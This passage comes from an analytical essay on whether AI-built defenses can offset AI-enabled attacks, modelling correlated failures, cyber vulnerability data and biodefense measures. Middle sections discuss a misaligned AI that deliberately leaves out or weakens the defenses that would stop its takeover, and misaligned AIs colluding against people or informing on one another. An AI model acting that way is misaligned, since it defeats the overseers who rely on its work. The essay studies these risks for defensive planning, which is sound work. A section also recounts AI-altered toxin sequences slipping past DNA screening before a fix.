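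The 10% failure rates here exclude failures from the shared cause. A modeler who estimates these rates from records of real attacks has to subtract those failures first, or the model counts them twice. If each layer fails 10% of the time *including* the shared cause, its separate failure rate is only about 5.3%, and *c* can't be above 10%.

### Where the dependence comes from

Nuclear engineers look for this problem systematically. In its risk models, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause could disable the whole group. A similar list for AI defenses has three main entries:

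- Shared developers, data and training methods, which can give different systems the same blind spots.
- Shared infrastructure, such as one cloud provider whose failure stops every layer.
- Concentrated control, where one company, government or AI can alter or switch off many defenses. Buterin warned that a powerful AI could take over centrally run defenses and use them to attack.

Using several suppliers doesn't always remove the dependence. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organizations can meet the usual standards for independent checking and still license the same model.

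People working separately made similar mistakes long before AI. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 AI-written versions and a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Some of these shared failures were between versions written by different coding agents or in different programming languages.

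Redundancy still lowered the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three that voted by majority. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single version. Voting removed the mistakes that only one version made, but not those that two of the three shared. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a more varied set of AI programmers might also misread.

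Better models may share more mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are now old, and neither study tested defenses. The results are a good reason to doubt independence, but they don't supply a value for *c*.

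Ghanem proposes a more direct measurement for software, which compares how often an AI checker misses the AI programmer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by outsiders. If the checker misses 30% of the programmer's flaws but 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, so flaws get past the pair three times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether AIs that write, defend and test software all fail together.

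A mediocre defense can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons than the others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety techniques. Suppose the hospital replaces its third AI layer with an older system that works differently and fails 40% of the time. The risk is then 0.4 × (5% + 95% × 1%), or 2.4%, which is less than half the earlier figure even though the new layer fails four times as often as the one it replaced. The swap would reduce the risk as long as the older system failed less than about 86% of the time.

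### When a misaligned AI designs the defenses

The failures so far are accidents. A misaligned AI could also trigger a common-cause failure on purpose, and commenters on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay debated how likely that is. The researcher Abram Demski shared Kokotajlo's worry that the AIs designing the defenses would be the same ones planning a takeover. Those AIs could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. Demski wasn't sure that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

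Tom Davidson thought people might notice the gap. A company's employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Davidson doubted that the company would go to this much trouble and wasn't sure how much the comparison would help, but he was more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

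Kokotajlo replied that suspicion of the AI wouldn't become consensus, and compared the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways to keep AI companies from gaining too much power, and quite plausibly OpenAI is doing none of them. Few people conclude from this that OpenAI is malicious, because people don't strongly agree on what it should be doing. A misaligned AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. Some employees would recognize this, but too few to change what the company does.

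Lukas Finnveden objected that the comparison depends on who applies the pressure. A few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot, and he thought a company's power over its own AI was closer to the second case. Kokotajlo conceded that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation. He was imagining a company where the leaders trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, and only a few junior employees are suspicious of it.

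Kokotajlo's answer is convincing on the comparison as a test of the AI. But people can also use the experts' list to decide what to build. A city can buy the air filters its own engineers recommend without first deciding whether an AI is misaligned. This approach still needs funding. It works for defenses that people can design, make and inspect without the AI's help, such as filters, stockpiled masks and offline backups, but it does little for a defense that only a superintelligence could invent.

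### Whether the AIs would side with one another

Having several competing AIs would be a weaker safeguard if they joined forces against people, and Finnveden warned that misaligned AIs might do this. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of the AIs might do better by helping humanity. For example, if three AIs divided the future equally, each would get a third, but people could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two.

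A simple inequality shows what this depends on. Suppose *n* AIs would share the gains equally, their takeover would succeed with probability *p*, people offer one AI a share *s*, and that AI thinks they will honor the offer with probability *h*. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, and expects the deal to defeat the others, it prefers the deal when

*h* × *s* > *p* ÷ *n*

If *p* is 90% and there are three AIs, each expects 30%. An offer of 80% is then enough if an AI believes there is more than a 37.5% chance that people will honor it. With ten AIs, each expects only 9%, so a much smaller offer could work.

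The commenter Thane Ruthenis thought any such deal would be fake. People can't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or check that it will comply, so it would betray them once they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would give them tools that didn't work.

Davidson pointed out that only one AI has to inform on the others. He also thought people could make more credible offers than the AIs could, because people can use legal institutions they intend to keep, whereas AIs planning an illegal takeover have less reason to trust one another. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. Finnveden answered that the AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He added that people probably couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth once the AIs were capable enough. He thought it less than 50% likely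 that people would offer a large share of all future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that an AI might settle for far less if extra resources matter less to it the more it has, and that a few people could make the offer without waiting for everyone to agree.

Ruthenis's objection is strongest against an alliance in which the AI gains power first and keeps its promises later. An AI informer doesn't have to be trustworthy if it gives people evidence they can check, but if the evidence is too complicated for them to judge, they have to take its word. A modeler should therefore estimate separately how likely rival AIs are to coordinate, rather than assume that they will fail independently or always act together.

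### Whether good AI can match bad AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has examined the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that people with AI they can trust can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Under this assumption, if unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and people have 99%, people should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

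The name comes from an argument about symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

The assumption depends on several conditions. People's AI must be about as capable as the unaligned AI, so the assumption could fail if one developer had a long lead. The owners of the AI must let it follow good strategies, including ones they don't fully understand. They must also care about the long term and keep their resources. Christiano worries that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

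Copying is also a poor answer to some attacks. An AI can release a pathogen without risk of infection, and people gain nothing by releasing one in return. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration partly because biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. The assumption that copying works is more plausible in a contest for money or scientific progress than in one where a side can win by destroying things.

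In 2022 the researcher Steven Byrnes asked what good AI would need to protect the world from out-of-control AI that somebody else builds. It would need defenses that can keep up with attacks, owners who trust it with enough power, and laws and public opinion that let it act. Byrnes was pessimistic about meeting these conditions. A hostile AI can break into a stranger's computer, and a law-abiding AI can't break in after it to stop it. The law-abiding AI has other advantages, such as help from the police and from the owners of the computers under attack.

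Even success might be temporary. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that a few superintelligences under human control could coexist for a while but not indefinitely, and that hope lies in a worldwide moratorium.

### Finding where the verdict flips

Nobody knows the right value of *c*, so it makes sense to vary it and see when the conclusion changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious attacks on a country succeed 2% of the time today, and that attackers with AI would succeed 10% of the time against the same defenses. The country can install three AI layers like the hospital's, either in place of its old defenses or alongside them. The old defenses don't share the AI's weakness.

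| Probability of the shared cause | AI layers replace the old defenses | AI layers added to the old defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 30.1% | 3.0% |

If the AI layers replace the old defenses, they cancel the added danger when *c* is below about 1.9%, reduce it when *c* is between 1.9% and 9.9%, and amplify it above that. If the country keeps its old defenses, the AI layers cancel the added danger until *c* reaches about 20%, and they amplify it only if the AI can disable the old defenses too. Two experts who put *c* at 3% and 8% can therefore agree that the AI layers reduce the added danger in the first case and cancel it in the second.

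Attackers also succeed 10% of the time here when defenders refuse to use AI. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those.

The value of *c* depends on who is attacking. A criminal has to discover the shared weakness, while an AI that runs all three layers already controls them. Suppose *c* is 1% for criminals and 90% for the AI, and the AI makes 5% of the serious attempts. The average across all attempts is about 5.5%, which greatly overstates the danger from criminals and greatly understates the danger from the AI. The modeler should report the two values separately.

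How long the shared weakness lasts also matters. If *c* is 5% for each attack and there are 100 attacks a year, about five succeed every year. If instead there is a 5% chance each year that a weakness lets every attack succeed, most years pass with almost no successes, but about one year in 20 is a disaster. The average number of successful attacks per year is nearly the same in both cases.

Defenders can narrow the estimate for accidental failures by running all the layers against the same realistic attacks and counting how often every layer fails. About 160 independent tests without a joint failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.9%, the threshold at which the first verdict in the table changes. But a misaligned AI could behave well in every test and fail deliberately later.

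For deliberate failures, a modeler has to look at who controls the defenses and what the AIs have in common. Useful evidence includes how many defenses depend on one company's models, who can alter or switch off those defenses, and whether AIs from different developers misbehave in the same ways. Davidson's comparison would also help if someone recorded how often independent experts find an important defense that the AI left out.

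## Fitting the model to cybersecurity

Applying these models to software requires estimates of how fast attackers and defenders find flaws, how fast owners repair them, how many flaws attackers use and how soon, and how much damage follows. Security companies, governments and AI developers publish figures on most of this, but they collect them for their own purposes, so few measure exactly these quantities.

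### How many flaws attackers use

Software makers and researchers record newly disclosed flaws in a shared public catalog called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

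This count helps estimate how fast defenders learn of flaws, but not how fast programmers create them, because a flaw can be years old when someone publishes it. Changes in recording habits also affect the count. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the rise to organizations clearing backlogs of unrecorded flaws, and to people examining open-source projects that had received little attention.

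VulnCheck also lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2026 the number of new listings has stayed near 1.4% of the number of new flaws. If that share had been the same in 2025, attackers would now be using more than twice as many flaws. The actual rise is smaller because the share was higher in 2025. The table combines VulnCheck's listings with the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026):

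| Period | New flaws per month | New exploited listings per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January–June 2026 | 5,800 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July–mid-November 2026 | 13,900 | 196 | 1.4% |

By mid-November, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, 54% more than in all of 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added 324 flaws to its smaller list by November 27, 45% more than in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

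Most of the increase came after June. In VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that exploited listings had grown 10% over the previous six months while new flaws had grown 45%. Exploitation didn't seem to be keeping up with discovery, although Garrity warned that it often follows months or years later. Since then, both monthly figures have risen about 2.4-fold. A model fitted only to the first half of the year would have predicted far too few exploited flaws.

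Some of that jump may come from changes in recording. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, shows only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, VulnCheck added about half of its listings for the year in the last two and a half months. Attackers may have sped up in the fall, or VulnCheck may have added many older cases at once.

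The chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw is better estimated by following the flaws published in a single year. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers had used about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. That figure is a minimum, since it will grow as attackers use more of those flaws and victims notice more attacks. The 1.4% figure doesn't measure this chance, because a flaw listed in 2026 may have been public since 2019, and attackers have had little time to use the ones published in November. Zero Day Clock declines to divide one count by the other, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE entries.

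### Whether discovery or repair is the bottleneck

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software and publishes running totals, so outsiders can compare the numbers at each stage from finding a flaw to fixing it. The November figures in this table come from Anthropic (2026). Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's May figures for reports and patches, and VulnCheck recorded the number of possible flaws.

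| Stage | By May 22 | By November 2 | Average per week in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Anthropic found possible flaws in open-source software about four times as fast as it reported them, and reported them more than six times as fast as the projects' maintainers, often volunteers, patched them. So checking and repair limit defense for this software, and a better tool for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog of unchecked and unpatched ones.

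VulnCheck presents the same project as a failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

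Anthropic's dashboard explains much of the difference. It counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never replied to the report. The 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. The dashboard's total was 421 when Garrity (2026) examined it in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It then rose by 208 while the ledger's total rose by 15, so repair is slow but hasn't stalled. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Anthropic sells the AI that finds them.

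Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,654 duplicates when it treats them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. In a model, the attacker's advantage depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaws, which the duplicates don't measure. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is a small clue to that rate.

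The totals give a rough minimum for repair time. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them more than five months later. The typical time from report to patch is therefore over five months, unless several hundred of those reports were duplicates or mistakes.

At 23 patches a week, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years, even if no more arrived. Many may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not security flaws. Six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. If maintainers everywhere rejected 19 of every 25 unchecked reports, the rate among curl's decided reports, about 2,000 real flaws would remain, and clearing them would take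 1.7 years. One project is a weak basis for that estimate, but it shows how much the clearing time depends on the quality of the reports.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the company's own explanation, that it has too few people to confirm what its models find. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate is weak evidence about the other 31,590, because Anthropic sends the flaws that look most serious for review first. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which gets reports out faster but shifts the checking to maintainers who are already behind.

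Better checking of flaws before they are reported might speed up repair. Cornelißen runs a small AI search that confirms every flaw before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The projects may also have been easier to deal with, so this is only weak evidence that checking helps, and 80% can't be taken as a general repair rate.

Getting a patch reviewed, released and installed may be harder than writing it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. These figures help estimate what AI can do without people, but they don't measure how long a maintainer would take to review and release a patch, or how many users would install it.

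Large companies can repair faster than volunteers. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. But even Microsoft struggled at first. At a meeting in May 2026, a manager said that Mythos was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished in Techdirt's *bug hunting*. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program.

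To tell whether a company is catching up, a modeler needs the number of known flaws still unpatched at the end of each month, which companies rarely publish. A rising number of patches isn't enough, because the number of known flaws is rising too. It also makes sense to give large vendors and volunteer projects separate repair rates.

If attackers use only a small share of flaws, owners who can identify those flaws can remove most of the risk by fixing them first. Severity scores are only a partial guide, since 61% of the flaws attacked within 90 days of publication were rated below "critical", according to Zero Day Clock. A CISA directive from June 2026 instead uses four criteria: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, federal agencies have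 three days to fix the flaw.

Since October 26, the curl project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. It made the change to cope with the number of reports, because more people can help assess and fix public ones. Attackers can read them too, so in a model the change raises both the repair rate and the rate at which attackers learn of minor flaws. This trade is probably good for curl, because over 90% of its recent reports were in those categories, and moving them leaves the private channel for serious ones.

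### How soon attacks begin

Estimates of the time from disclosure to attack differ widely. Garrity gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike, another security company, found that 88% of attacks for which someone had published working example code began within 48 hours of the code's publication. The companies are probably observing different sets of flaws. All three figures also leave out flaws that nobody attacks, so a modeler can't apply them to every new flaw.

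The choice matters a great deal when installation is slow. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Suppose that half of the remaining owners install a patch every 90 days, or every three days if they all move as fast as CISA's strictest deadline:

| Attacks begin after | Still exposed, 90-day pace | Still exposed, three-day pace |
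|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 98% | 63% |
| 7 days | 95% | 20% |
| 80 days | 54% | Almost none |

Most owners are exposed at the slower pace, whichever estimate is right. Installing faster helps a lot against attacks that begin after a week, but much less against those that begin within two days.

The fall from 120 to 80 days doesn't prove that attackers have become faster, because a rise in the number of new flaws can also shorten the median delay. Suppose attackers exploit ten of each month's new flaws in the first month and ten more a year later. With a steady flow of flaws, half of those exploited in any month are new. If the flow then doubles, attackers exploit 20 new flaws and ten old ones that month, so the median delay falls sharply even though they treat each flaw exactly as before. Garrity's other figures also show little sign that attackers sped up in the first half of 2026. They used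 about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

In that period, 23% of newly listed flaws had been exploited on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. This was about 116 flaws in six months, slightly below the 2025 average of 128. If AI were already helping attackers find many flaws before defenders did, the count should have risen. But the count includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and it stops in June, before the large rise in exploited listings.

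### From exploited flaws to harm

A count of exploited flaws doesn't give the number of attacks or victims, because one listing may represent a single break-in or thousands. The count therefore doesn't directly supply the number of attempts *N*, the success rate *s* or the average damage *d* in the formula for expected harm.

Researchers can count attempted attacks with *honeypots*, decoy computers that record what attackers try. But the honeypots behind Zero Day Clock have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for operating systems and zero for Apple's products. Honeypots can show which attacks are becoming more common against machines on the open internet, but a modeler who used them to estimate all attacks would miss most attacks on personal computers.

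The PaperCut campaign of September 2026 compromised at least 440 installations, which shows how many victims one attacker can reach. Its speed and scale are useful for testing a model's extreme cases, but they would be poor estimates of the average because campaigns that fail or reach few victims rarely get as much attention.

Harm can follow within hours of a break-in. SANS (2026), a security training organization, describes *ransomware* attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers started locking files less than four hours after entry, and in some cases after 55 minutes. A defense that takes a day to isolate a compromised computer would be too late. Many victims had also moved to newer devices without resetting their old passwords, so a model that counted those organizations as protected after the upgrade would have underestimated *s*.

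These sources don't provide a value for *d*. A modeler could estimate it from insurance claims, ransom payments and downtime at hospitals or factories. Those records leave out victims who don't report attacks, and they usually arrive too late to show changes from the last few months.

### Will the surge pass?

On an optimistic reading, people are using AI to find and repair software flaws that have built up over decades, and once most are repaired, attackers will have far fewer to exploit. Garrity expects that giving defenders access to advanced models will more likely help them strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. That is consistent with defenders fixing flaws before attackers can use them, although attackers may not have had time to use the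 rest.

On the pessimistic reading, programmers will keep adding flaws as fast as defenders remove them. More people now write software with AI, and Anthropic is betting that this will increase demand for automatic scanning, according to CyberScoop. If AI leads people to write four times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, scanners have to catch three-quarters of the new flaws before release to keep flaws from reaching released software faster than before.

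In Epoch AI's monthly counts, the number of new flaws grew by 22–26% a month from July to September, by 14% in October and by 1% in November. Flaws rated high or critical fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November. This leveling off is consistent with the optimists' view, but a shortage of people to check reports would also produce it, and Glasswing has thousands of possible flaws waiting to be checked. The total may not have peaked, since the first five days of December averaged about 660 new flaws a day, compared with 574 in November.

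Better evidence would come from looking at the flaws themselves:

| Measurement | If the surge is passing | If the pressure will last |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the code with newly found flaws | Mostly old | Increasingly new |
| A better AI searches code that an earlier one has cleaned | Finds little | Finds many more |
| Overlap between independent searches | Rises | Stays low |
| Flaws in each month's new code | Fall | Stay level or rise |

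The overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws are left, the same way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program, a second team finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws, so the program has about 100. The two teams have found 80 between them, which leaves about 20. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard to find or if both teams use the same AI, because the teams will tend to miss the same flaws.

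The surge in flaws found in old code will probably pass, because a program that nobody changes has a limited number of them. The outlook for new code is much less clear, because the public counts don't separate it from old code. The two readings also concern different dates, since even if new software becomes very safe, attackers can keep using old flaws wherever owners haven't installed the repairs. Weakly protected organizations may take years to install them. A modeler should therefore estimate separately when developers will stop releasing many serious flaws and when most users will be running the safer software.

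## Fitting the model to biological threats

Biological defenses are slower to deploy than software defenses because someone has to manufacture the vaccines, masks or air filters and get them to people. An outbreak also keeps growing after investigators find its source. By contrast, a software company can send one patch to a million customers overnight, and a hospital can restore a hacked computer from a backup. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review of AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) calls biological vulnerabilities "drastically harder to patch" than those in software.

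For a contagious disease, the damage from a successful attack (*d* in the formula for expected harm) depends on the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one, so a small improvement in defense near that threshold can prevent more harm than a large improvement far from it.

Cybersecurity has records of hundreds of exploited flaws a year, but large biological attacks are too rare to fit a model to directly. A modeler has to estimate each defense's effect separately and then combine the estimates.

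### An eighteenfold cut

Vitalik Buterin combined three such estimates in his reply to *AI 2027*. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold. Telling infected people at once that they need to quarantine might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system's defenses in the airways 1.5-fold. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases, has a reproduction number of about 12 to 18 where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring that to between 0.7 and 1, so measles could no longer grow. But Buterin gave the total as "perhaps 10-20x", and a tenfold cut would leave the number at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. He cited no trials for the three factors, so they are better read as targets than measurements.

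The calculation also assumes that each measure reaches all transmission. If a measure divides transmission by *m* but reaches only a share *c* of it, the fraction left is

1 − *c* × (1 − 1/*m*)

If each measure covers half of transmission, cleaner air alone leaves 62.5% of transmission, fast testing alone leaves 66.7%, and immune support alone leaves 83.3%. Multiplying these shares gives 34.7% for all three together, which is only a 2.9-fold reduction.

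| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined cut | A reproduction number of 3 becomes | A reproduction number of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 5.1-fold | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 | 6.3 |

At half coverage, the defenses cut a disease's reproduction number from 3 to 1.04, which is just too high for containment. In the standard epidemic model, where everyone starts out susceptible and mixes evenly, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 eventually infects 94% of people, and one with 1.04 infects about 8%. Measles, with a reproduction number of 18, would infect almost everyone with or without the same defenses. A modeler therefore has to specify the disease before assigning clean air a percentage of harm prevented.

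### Whether the effects multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. This fails if the same places get all the measures. Suppose all three reach the same half of transmission, perhaps because rich cities install them and poor ones don't. That half falls to an eighteenth and the other half doesn't change, so total transmission falls only 1.9-fold. A reproduction number of 3 then falls to 1.58, and about 63% of people catch the disease instead of 8%.

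The measures can also prevent some of the same infections. Quarantine sends infected people home, where they may infect their families, and clean air in offices and schools doesn't prevent those infections.

The threefold cut in transmission from testing depends on when people get their results. Suppose a fifth of transmission happens before an infected person gets a result, and the result prevents 80% of the rest. That leaves 36% of transmission (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), a 2.8-fold cut and close to Buterin's figure. If half of transmission happens before the result, 60% is left and the cut is 1.7-fold. That change alone lowers the total cut from 18-fold to 10-fold. If a disease spreads before it causes symptoms, people who feel well therefore need routine testing, which costs far more than testing the sick.

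### Clean air, early warning and vaccines

Buildings can clean their air with ventilation, filters or far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill airborne germs with light that barely penetrates skin. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is proportional to the rate at which people exhale it divided by the rate at which it is removed. If ventilation replaces a classroom's air twice an hour, cutting the virus to a quarter takes the equivalent of eight air changes an hour, so filters or lamps have to supply the other six.

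Reducing the virus people inhale to a quarter can cut infections by much less than fourfold. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), so someone who breathes in a dose of 3 has a 95% chance of infection. A quarter of that dose still gives a 53% chance, which is only a 1.8-fold reduction. At very low doses, infections fall almost in proportion to the dose. Cleaning the air therefore helps least in the crowded rooms where an outbreak spreads fastest, unless those rooms get much stronger equipment.

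Tests in a chamber can measure how many germs a lamp kills, but a modeler needs trials that count infections among people. Those trials tend to underestimate how many infections lamps would prevent if they were installed everywhere. If lamps prevent half the infections in a nursing home's common rooms, but half of all the residents' infections happen elsewhere, total infections in the trial will fall by only 25%.

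*Metagenomic sequencing* can provide early warning. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's wastewater, so it can detect a virus nobody has seen before. Buterin notes that ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they look for sequences scientists already know.

A better detector gains more time when the disease spreads more slowly. Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 3, each round of infection takes five days, and a warning system raises the alarm at 10,000 infections. An outbreak that starts with one case reaches that number in about 42 days. A system ten times as sensitive raises the alarm at 1,000 infections, about 10 days sooner. If cleaner air has already lowered the reproduction number to 1.5, the same improvement gains 28 days.

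Vaccines benefit from slower spread in the same way. In 2020 it took about 11 months to get from the published genome of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorization of a vaccine that had passed a large trial. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days. The next table shows how far an outbreak would grow in each period, again with five days per round of infection:

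| Reproduction number | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 330 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Until most people have had it | Until most people have had it |
| 1.5 | 3,300-fold | Until a majority have had it |
| 1.04 | 2.3-fold | 15-fold |

Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late for a disease that triples every five days, but if other measures have nearly stopped the spread, it arrives when the outbreak has little more than doubled. Because these defenses work better together than apart, a model that gives each one a separate percentage will undervalue the combination. The table still overstates the benefit of vaccines, because it leaves out the time needed to make and give the doses after authorization.

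### A screening weakness found and repaired

Screening acts before anyone has made a pathogen. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The software can miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different.

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, tested this while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to write altered versions of the code for a known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Virtually all the sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council saw their paper at the workshop, he told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

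Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with the companies on a repair before publishing the weakness. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* two years after the workshop. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, updated software can flag dangerous proteins even when design tools have altered their sequences. The trade site GlobalSpec reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

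Entering this in a model as a rise from almost nothing to 97% would be wrong, because the first test used versions of one toxin and the second figure covers only the sequences judged most dangerous. The designs were also computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as real proteins. The miss rate for working designs could be well below 3% if most of the missed designs wouldn't work, or well above 3% if most of the caught ones wouldn't.

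The case is a good small example of co-evolution. Scientists built the design tools mainly for medicine, the tools weakened a defense, and defenders used the same tools to find and repair the weakness before making it public. The repair went well partly because this defense is software, so a few companies could update it without manufacturing anything. It will become outdated as design tools improve, so screening companies have to repeat the test with each new generation of tools. Teran reports that a new protein-design program, about ten times faster than its predecessor, was released as open-source software in December 2025, two months after the *Science* paper.

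Companies also have to use the software. Suppose those that screen handle 80% of orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones they receive. If attackers choose companies at random, in proportion to order volume, screening stops 78% of dangerous orders. Raising the software's detection rate to 99% increases that to 79%, while getting every company to screen increases it to 97%. The gain from getting every company to screen is probably larger in practice, because an attacker won't choose a company at random.

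Screening DNA orders is voluntary in the United States. A bill that senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require DNA companies to screen orders and check who their customers are. Teran notes that analysts are concerned the bill relies on comparing sequences with known threats, a method that AI can defeat by redesigning the sequences. The analysts would rather explore software that predicts what a sequence does. Checking customers' identities would help with either method, since it doesn't depend on recognizing the sequence.

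### How much AI helps an attacker

A modeler needs to know how much danger AI adds to work out whether these defenses cancel it. The best experiment on this so far is the randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off.

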